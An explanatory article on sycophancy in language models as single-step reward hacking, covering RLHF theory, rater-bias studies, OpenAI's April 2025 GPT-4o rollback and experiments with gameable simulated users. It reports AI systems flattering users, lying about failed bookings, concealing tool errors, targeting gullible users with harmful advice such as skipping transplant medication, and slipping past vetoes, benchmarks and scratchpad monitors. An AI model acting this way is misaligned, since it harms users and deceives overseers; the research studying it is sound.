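# Sycophancy as single-step reward hacking, and hindsight feedback as a remedy

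## What sycophancy, reward hacking and hindsight feedback mean

In research on language models, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that you should wait 24 hours before filing a missing person report, and ask for a comment. The belief is false, and a family that acts on it loses a day. The chatbot could correct the user in a sentence, or it could agree and give fluent reasons for waiting. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared replies like these for 266 misconceptions, including this one, using the scoring model from the training of Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. The agreeing reply scored higher than the plain correction 95% of the time.

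The 95% figure comes from an uneven comparison. The truthful reply corrected the user without any explanation, while the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the truthful reply also explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots flatter people, but it does show that a score meant to track human preferences can be higher for a falsehood than for the truth. Developers train chatbots to raise that kind of score.

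### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the older sense of "sycophancy" assumes a human motive, because the sycophant is insincere for personal gain. Most recent research on language models drops the motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, since researchers can't directly observe any intention behind it in most experiments.

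Researchers have not agreed on what sycophancy is. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, which described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term "regardless of long-term consequences". The more widely adopted definition, from Sharma and colleagues, is that the model gives answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition is narrower and leaves out consequences. The argument about hindsight feedback involves consequences, which is a good reason to keep both truth and the user's interests in the definition.

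*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses an even stricter definition. It counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when the reply matches the user's incorrect claim, and it includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Without that condition, a model that agreed because it had the fact wrong would also be counted as sycophantic.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 to see how far such definitions diverge. They sorted the behaviours by whether the reply favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. The largest group, 44 papers, studied open agreement with a factual or logical error. Only one paper studied implied deference to the user's abilities or character. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic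 model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice.

The same team asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed a good deal over which behaviours qualify. The one they rated most sycophantic was switching from a correct position to an incorrect one after the user pushes back.

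### How training on human ratings works

Of those experts, 88.7% also agreed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or similar preference learning is the main source of sycophancy. RLHF starts from a model that already writes usable replies, because developers have trained it on large amounts of text and usually on example answers, and then proceeds in three stages.

The first is collecting comparisons. People, often crowd-workers, see a prompt with two or more replies and pick the one they prefer. In some versions, another language model picks instead. Whoever or whatever makes this judgement is called the overseer. The overseer need not be the user. In the experiment on misconceptions, for instance, the crowd-workers who compared replies were not the people who held the false beliefs.

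People cannot read every reply that training produces, so in the second stage developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, and fitting adjusts it until the replies overseers chose tend to get higher numbers than those they rejected.

The last step is to train the chatbot itself. Researchers call it the policy, which means a rule that turns a situation into an action. Here, the situation is a conversation and the action is a reply. The policy writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

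Nobody in this process writes down an instruction to agree with users. If overseers pick the agreeable reply somewhat too often, the reward model reproduces the tilt and policy training amplifies it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) strips the situation down to one choice. The policy either agrees with the user's stated belief or gives an honest correction, and a label of "preferred" or "not preferred" comes back. Sycophancy pays whenever

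P(preferred | agree) > P(preferred | correct).

Even if the gap were small, with agreement earning the label 55% of the time and honesty 50%, training that only maximised the label would end in agreement.

### Reward hacking in one step or several

Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and traces the problem to a mismatch between what designers intend and what the reward measures. There is almost no mismatch in chess, where the rules determine who has won, but there is a large one in conversation, because designers want replies that help people and the reward measures which replies people like when they read them.

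The agreeing reply about the missing person clearly fits that definition. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) already called sycophancy a basic form of reward hacking, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it among the major forms.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) dissents, arguing that factual sycophancy is probably a fault in how models take in information from the prompt generally, with too much weight given to the user's position. One finding in favour of this view is that when a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models side with the outside source more often, which would be unexpected if they were only in the habit of pleasing the user. But an unwanted reply that scores well is still reward hacking, whatever caused the tendency. The dissent does raise doubts about how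 much a better reward could achieve, since no longer rewarding agreement might leave some of the overweighting in place.

Farquhar and colleagues split reward hacking in two:

- **Single-step reward hacking:** the policy takes one undesired action and that action receives a high reward.
- **Multi-step reward hacking:** the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and collects a high total reward, where at least two of the steps are jointly needed for that total and neither suffices alone.

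Suppose a policy is rewarded for the number of tests its program passes. It can write a function with a chain of if-statements, one for each test, that returns the answer that test expects. The program then passes every test without solving the underlying problem. This is single-step reward hacking, because the policy writes the whole program in one action.

If the policy also writes the tests before it writes the program, and is rewarded for correct tests without a check that they are thorough, it can write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass, followed by a trivial program. The easy tests earn no more by themselves than thorough ones would, and the trivial program would fail thorough tests, but together they get full marks. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, report that both tricks turned up in their experiments. They worry more about the multi-step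 kind, partly because a longer plan gives a policy more chances to undermine the evaluation.

Sycophantic agreement, like the if-statements, is a single-step hack. The user states a belief, the policy agrees in one reply, and the reward model gives that reply a high score, which doesn't depend on any earlier or later action. Farquhar and colleagues classify sycophancy as single-step for this reason, and they concede that MONA, their training method against multi-step hacking, cannot solve it.

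All of this depends on what counts as a step. In their usage, a step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response it can react to, so the natural step in a chat is a single turn. But a hack isn't multi-step just because the conversation has several turns. Sharma and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologises and switches to India when the user doubts it. The conversation continues for another turn, but the model gives in within a single reply, and if that reply scores well, it does so without help from any other reply.

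Flattery that builds up over several turns can be multi-step reward hacking. For example, an assistant might praise a user's business sense for several turns and then endorse the user's bad business plan, with the user giving a single rating at the end. If the praise alone would not have earned a top rating, and the endorsement would have been unconvincing without the praise, then the conversation fits the multi-step definition because the rating depended on both. If the user had instead rated every turn and liked each one, the same conversation would be a series of single-step hacks.

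Something like the slow version does occur. Ye and colleagues describe research in which models under pressure soften a correct assessment little by little, so that no single reply clearly reverses it. They also cite Anthropic's figures from real use of its Claude models, where the rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations with user pushback and 9% in the rest. Those percentages don't show whether the turns depended on one another in the way the multi-step definition requires.

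Whether a behaviour counts as a single-step hack also depends on how the trainer defines a step. Farquhar and colleagues treat step size as a design choice and advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a trainer scored and optimised whole conversations as single units, the slow flattery would become a single-step hack, even though its wording would be the same.

### Foresight and hindsight feedback

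Foresight feedback rests on the overseer's own prediction of what an action will lead to, while hindsight feedback is given after the overseer has seen an outcome. For example, a shop assistant might sell you walking boots and assure you that they are waterproof. If you rate the sale as you leave, you are giving foresight feedback. You can only go by how you expect the boots to perform, and much of that expectation came from the assistant. If you rate the sale a month later, after walking in the rain, you are giving hindsight feedback, because you have seen how the boots performed.

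A shop assistant who is rated as customers leave can earn better ratings by raising their hopes, even if the product is bad. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in RLHF. The overseer's prediction of the outcome depends partly on what the AI system has just told them, so a policy can earn more reward by making that prediction more optimistic without improving the outcome. The paper's main example is a shopping chatbot that falsely claims a product meets the customer's requirements. This is sycophancy in the broad sense of telling people what they want to hear. A definition limited to agreement with a user's claim would miss it, because the customer need not start with a false belief.

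Waiting a month for every rating is slow, and it would be wrong to let people suffer the results of bad advice just to collect their opinion of it. Liang and colleagues therefore use a world model, which simulates what happens after a reply, including the consequences for the user. The overseer rates the reply after seeing the simulated outcome. "Hindsight" covers both simulated outcomes and real ones, such as the month with the boots.

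Foresight feedback can also be based on extensive research. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah would let an overseer do thousands of hours of research into an action's likely consequences before approving it, as long as the approval does not depend on its actual consequences. In the missing-person exchange, an overseer giving foresight feedback has to judge whether waiting a day sounds like good advice, and may know no better than the user. With hindsight feedback, the overseer would also learn that the family had lost a day by waiting needlessly.

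Liang and colleagues argue that showing overseers a simulated outcome before they rate a model's response removes the model's incentive to please people with false hopes. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, respond that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step reward hacking. They argue that for future superhuman models it will be safer to keep foresight feedback and address single-step hacks such as sycophancy in other ways.

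## How preference comparisons come to reward agreement

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that human raters reward agreement, and Sharma and colleagues tested this in 2023. They first showed that five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) deferred to their users. For example, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five had learned from human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in that feedback.

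"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd-workers' choices, on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how each feature changed the chance that the crowd-worker had picked a reply. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The effects were modest, with no single feature shifting the chance of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

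In the experiment on 266 misconceptions, truthful replies were least likely to be preferred on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. On these, Claude 2's reward model preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time, even when the alternative was a correction with an explanation. Five crowd-workers also judged each pair without looking anything up, and they chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

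The effect of training on these preferences was less clear. When the team sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, feedback on users' arguments became more sycophantic, but the model repeated fewer of the users' mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, both kinds of sycophancy increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed too.

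### How strong the raters' tilt is

Later work suggests that the tilt is small on average and very uneven. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and had a language model produce two versions of each answer that differed mainly in how much they agreed with the user. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, showing no overall preference, and the four reward models favoured it at a similar rate. However, the paper's sample of a sycophantic rewrite praises the user's "insightful question", and people who recognise such obvious flattery may still be persuaded by a well-argued falsehood.

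In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed existing datasets, including hh-rlhf. They had a language model rate each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. They then calculated how often the chosen reply was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was +10.6% in hh-rlhf, +8.6% in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote on replies from competing models) and only +1.5% in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

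Much of that preference is harmless, because agreeing with a valid factual claim is correct. On such claims, the preference was above 14% in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, it was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in hh-rlhf and −2.3% in Community Alignment. So some groups of raters favour agreement when they shouldn't on some kinds of prompt, but this isn't a general preference for flattery.

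### How training enlarges a gap in scores

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement and when it reduces it. For a prompt x in which the user states a false belief, the agreement indicator A(x, y) is 1 if the reply y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. A policy's sycophancy on that prompt is the probability that it writes a reply with A = 1. They compare the trained policy's sycophancy with that of the base policy, π_base, which is the model before RLHF.

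In their analysis, RLHF maximises the reward r(x, y) but also charges the policy for moving away from the base policy. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β is the strength of the optimisation: the larger it is, the less it costs to move away. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

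π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr), then divides by a constant Z so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 30% of the base policy's replies agree with a false belief and 70% correct it, and that the reward model gives every agreeing reply 1.0 and every correction 0.5. With β = 2, the agreeing replies have a total weight of 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22, and the corrections have 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.90. Agreement rises to 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54%. With β = 4 and the same reward model, it rises to about 76%. If agreement scored 0.2 instead of 1.0, training with β = 2 would cut its share from 30% to about 19%.

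Theorem 1 of the paper covers the general case, in which scores vary from reply to reply:

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is over replies from the base policy, and it is positive if agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(βr) than corrections do. With a yes-or-no indicator for agreement, it equals the share of agreeing replies, times the share of corrections, times the difference between those two averages. In the example with β = 2, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) ≈ 0.98. Dividing by 4.12 gives 0.24, which is the rise in agreement from 30% to 54%. If the base policy never agrees with a false belief, the covariance is zero and training does not increase agreement.

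The theorem holds for any bounded feature of a reply, so the same formula would describe a drift towards longer answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biases that come from the rater's state instead of the user's beliefs.

When optimisation is weak, β is small and exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so only average scores matter. Agreement then rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average score the mean reward gap.

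Under strong optimisation, the mean gap can wrongly predict whether agreement rises or falls, because exp(βr) gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose again that 30% of base replies agree, each scoring 1. Almost all corrections score 0, but one in a hundred is excellent and scores 3. The mean gap favours agreement, and with β = 1 agreement rises to about 50%. With β = 3 it falls to below 10%, because the few excellent corrections now outweigh all the other replies. Similarly, a rare flattering reply with a very high score could make agreement rise even when the mean gap favours correction.

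Developers can also optimise without training by using best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If U(y) is the share of base replies that score no higher than y, the change in agreement is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)). In the first example, every agreeing reply outscores every correction, so best-of-four returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections. That happens 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time, so agreement is 76%. With 16 draws, agreement is above 99%. Only the ranking of the replies matters, so these rates would be the same if every agreeing reply scored just barely above every correction.

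This helps explain the mixed results from 2023. Whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the prompt and the base policy as well as the reward model. Sharma and colleagues ran their best-of-N test on a version of Claude 1.3, whereas the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 began from a different starting point. The same reward model could therefore reduce one kind of sycophancy in the best-of-N test and increase it during reinforcement learning.

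### How raters' choices become a gap

Reward models commonly learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Fitting a reward model applies this in reverse, inferring scores from raters' choices. If raters pick one reply over another 62% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5, so the fitted scores will differ by about 0.5, the same gap as in the first example. A 62% preference for the agreeing reply is therefore enough to raise a policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 76% at β = 4.

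The gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. They measure raters' bias as the average log-odds in favour of agreement over all mixed pairs. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model can fit the raters' choices exactly and there is enough data, the mean reward gap is positive if and only if this bias is positive.

Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee that agreement is rewarded. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (about −0.09), because each near-certain loss counts for far more than a narrow win. Weak optimisation would then reduce agreement, even though an audit that only counted how often raters chose the agreeing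 reply would suggest an increase.

Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the paper also gives a margin of error. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a bias above roughly 0.22 in log-odds still guarantees a positive gap. The 62% raters have a bias of 0.5, which is well above that threshold.

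Raters may have this bias because they prefer the reply that seems kinder to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and choose the reply that matches their own opinion. If shared beliefs explain much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models.

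They didn't test the conjecture. It would predict the large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slightly larger overall preference for agreement in hh-rlhf than in Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence either way.

### Whether real reward models have the gap

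To find out how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues used trivia and common-misconception questions in which the user hints at an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

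On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, so increasing model size within this range did not help. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

The theory predicts that optimisation makes a model less sycophantic on the other 60–70% of prompts, which favoured correction. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise interprets the paper as showing that RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on bias in the comparisons.

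The 30–40% figure is best treated as rough because the experiment did not control for tone or length. The instruction for agreeing replies ruled out acknowledging that the user could be wrong, so those replies may have sounded more confident and encouraging. A reward model that scores confident replies higher would produce a gap even if agreement itself had no effect on the score. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. In one of the three that the paper prints as random samples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing is unlikely to mislead anyone.

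The team next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted. The design partly ensures this result, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning replies. But the test also provides evidence that a gap between replies written to order carries over to the replies another model gives spontaneously.

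The team also found that the language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. The comparison in the main results pools all prompts, so it doesn't show whether training moved the two groups in opposite directions.

### Replacing the raters or penalising agreement

If the problem starts with human raters, one remedy is to use feedback from written rules or other models instead. Shapira and colleagues see some support for this in their analysis. But AI raters can have the same bias, or a worse one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial language models, acting as judges in the test with paired answers to opinionated questions, chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

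Written rules can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, against 20 such rubrics and against 20 that rewarded the opposite of each value.

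After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained against those values. The difference was 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and kept growing, as one would expect if longer training acts like a larger β. The effect is modest, and the team had searched for values that would produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

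Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. They consider all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, and look for the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, again measured by KL divergence. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary RLHF will produce it if every agreeing reply loses a fixed amount of reward λ:

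corrected reward = r − λA, where λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the first example, λ is 0.5, so agreement scores 0.5, the same as correction, and training leaves the rate of agreement at 30%. If corrections already have the advantage, λ is zero and the rewards don't change. Because all agreeing replies lose the same amount, a clear and careful one still scores higher than a sloppy one. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation in practice, so the paper also derives a version with a single λ for all false beliefs.

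The penalty is designed only to stop training from making sycophancy worse. Training leaves the share of replies that agree at 30%, and a developer who wanted a lower share would need a larger penalty than the formula gives.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had tried a similar penalty a little over a year before this analysis, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to score each reply for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the highest-reward comment out of up to 32. As the number of samples grew, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the corrected one.

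That result shows that a penalty can work under best-of-N sampling with at most 32 samples. Full reinforcement learning would optimize harder against the probe, and Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle. Shapira and colleagues have a related worry that any automatic detector of agreement may miss replies that endorse a belief through selective framing without saying "yes". A policy trained to avoid the penalty may learn to write such replies. Neither team measured whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

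The task is also easier for poems than for factual questions, because a comment on a poem shouldn't depend on whether the user likes it. The developer can penalise that dependence without knowing whether the poem is any good. Agreeing with a user's factual belief, however, is often correct. The indicator A records only whether the reply sides with the user, so it is 1 whether the reply agrees with the false belief that you should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person or with the correct belief that you should report it at once. The formula of Shapira and colleagues therefore applies the penalty only to prompts that contain a false belief, and somebody has to identify those prompts.

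Suppose a developer skipped that step and applied λ = 0.5 everywhere, including to a prompt where the user is right, the base policy agrees 80% of the time, and agreement scores 0.3 higher than contradiction. Ordinary training with β = 2 would raise agreement to about 88%. With the penalty, training would lower it to about 73%, so the model would contradict a correct user more often than it did before training.

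The false beliefs in these experiments are easy to find because the trivia questions come with an answer key, which ordinary conversations lack. A developer could ask raters or another model to label the false beliefs in those conversations, but these labelers would probably make most of their mistakes on the hard misconceptions, where the crowd-workers in 2023 were already worst at choosing the truth.

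## What models learn from immediate approval

Replies in ordinary conversations can't be checked against an answer key, but users can rate them thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they read them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on those ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the resulting update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.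 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a more specific explanation on 2 May. ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

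Neither account gives the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement with a false belief, while users' ratings score agreement 1.0 higher than the correction. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. At 30% it still leads by 0.05. At 40% agreement leads by 0.1, so training would increase agreement. Starting from 20%, two changes that each added ten percentage points to the weight of the ratings would look harmless in separate tests but do damage together. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

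The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experts who chat with each model before release reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response despite the experts' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

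The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. In such tests, OpenAI looks partly at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to improve. A model that wins approval through flattery will do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and to let some volunteers try certain models before release. In April it had also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would have been a move towards hindsight feedback, but the longer list of changes in May does not include it.

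The episode fits the theory well, but it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It didn't publish measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, or a comparison with a model trained without those ratings.

### Simulated users with gameable feedback

An experiment from before the update comes closer to isolating the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to please simulated users. They call a user "gameable" if a harmful reply can win that user's positive feedback. Their training loop has four stages:

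1. The current model holds conversations with simulated users, starting from prepared situations.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rates each of the model's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations stand in for those with a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth for those with a thumbs-down. With 160 conversations, that means ten of each. The loop discards the rest.
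4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation makes replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely. The updated model then starts again from the first stage.

The loop doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a user normally rates one reply at a time. The loop also makes the user the overseer. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average, whereas the conversation alone gives it a good deal of information about a user.

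The team built four settings. In the first, the user is tempted by a harmful habit and wants support. In the second, the user asks a politically loaded question. In the third, the model tries to book something for the user, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. In the fourth, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication.

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. For example, when a chef who has survived an overdose asks about taking "a small hit" of heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained model calls it a great idea. In the booking setting, the model learned to claim that it had made bookings when it hadn't. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models,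 including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

In the experiments behind these first results, every user was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for the booking errors, which no user can see, but much less so for people who want help with an addiction, because many of them would rate honest advice highly. For the setting about harmful habits, the team therefore mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. A note in the model's memory described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

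Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and give them harmful advice, while it treated the rest appropriately. The paper compares the model's replies to two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who is ashamed of shouting at his staff and his wife. The two versions send the same message and differ only in the character traits on file. The model offers to help the independent Mateo understand his anger, but tells the gullible one to yell more often.

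The model could learn to target gameable users without seeing the word "gullible". In follow-up runs with 50% gameable users, the team replaced the word with an arbitrary cue, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original descriptions. When the team removed the memory note and left only subtle differences in the users' opening messages, the model struggled to tell users apart in a single turn but did better with two. When the opening messages were identical, it could still tell users apart by using the second turn, but it made many more mistakes. In these two harder conditions, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users and about 20% of those with other users were harmful.

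Without a clear cue to which users are gameable, a 2% minority probably wouldn't be enough to teach a model harmful replies. If the model can't tell users apart, and a harmful reply gains as much rating from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else, the reply breaks even when half the users are gameable. If only 2% are, the gain from each would have to be 49 times the loss from each of the others. A good cue removes this obstacle, and a chatbot that remembers its users may have plenty of cues.

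The experiment shows what training on ratings can do when some users are gameable, but it doesn't show how common such users are. All the users were simulated, and the team wrote the prompts that made some of them reward bad advice. The team also made the booking tool fail every time.

### Safeguards that failed

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety data, including hh-rlhf, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the training set.

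Next, the team used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. They tried several versions of the veto, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the settings about harmful habits and politics, the veto removed many of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that got through.

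In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but users still gave low ratings to replies that mentioned an error, so the model found another way to avoid mentioning one. In one case, the model had failed to book a weekend pass to a film festival for a user who worried about reading subtitles. Instead of mentioning the failure, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. That reply might pass for considerate advice, and an overseer would have to know about the failed booking to see what was wrong with it.

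Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. On Sharma and colleagues' benchmark for sycophantic answers, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% gameable users. A model trained entirely on gameable users, with safety data mixed in, scored 0.06, so it looked less sycophantic than the original model even though it still encouraged harmful habits. General benchmarks rarely include users who trigger the behaviour, so a developer would need to inspect conversations like those used in training.

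Reading the model's reasoning might not help much. Williams and colleagues trained a model with 10% gameable users, then gave it a private scratchpad that it had not had during training. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. A monitor that searched these notes for an admission of chasing ratings would therefore usually find nothing. The team also points out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

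### Mostly single-step hacks

Under the definitions of Farquhar and colleagues, most of what these models learned was single-step reward hacking.

| Setting | Model's turns | What the model learned | Kind of reward hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful habits | 1 | To encourage the habit | Single-step |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views | Single-step |
| Failed bookings | 2 | To lie, or steer the user away from booking | Mainly single-step |
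| Risky actions | 2 | To encourage the action | Possibly multi-step |

The conversations about habits and politics contain one reply and one rating, so the model can't carry out a longer plan. A false booking confirmation can also earn a high rating immediately. The model can keep up the lie in a second turn, but the first reply doesn't need that turn to earn approval.

The risky actions are harder to classify. In one conversation, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the model encourages the patient to take a break. The patient skips the dose and reports feeling free, and the model celebrates. The training loop ranks conversations by the ratings of both replies together, so the encouragement can raise the conversation's ranking by putting the patient in a good mood for the second turn. But the patient may also have liked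 hearing permission in the first turn. If that alone earned a top rating, the encouragement was a single-step hack, and the second turn only added to its reward. Rewarding each reply only for its own rating would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

The team also tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns. This gives little reassurance about long conversations, because training became unstable and the team concluded that its method was too weak an optimiser at that length.

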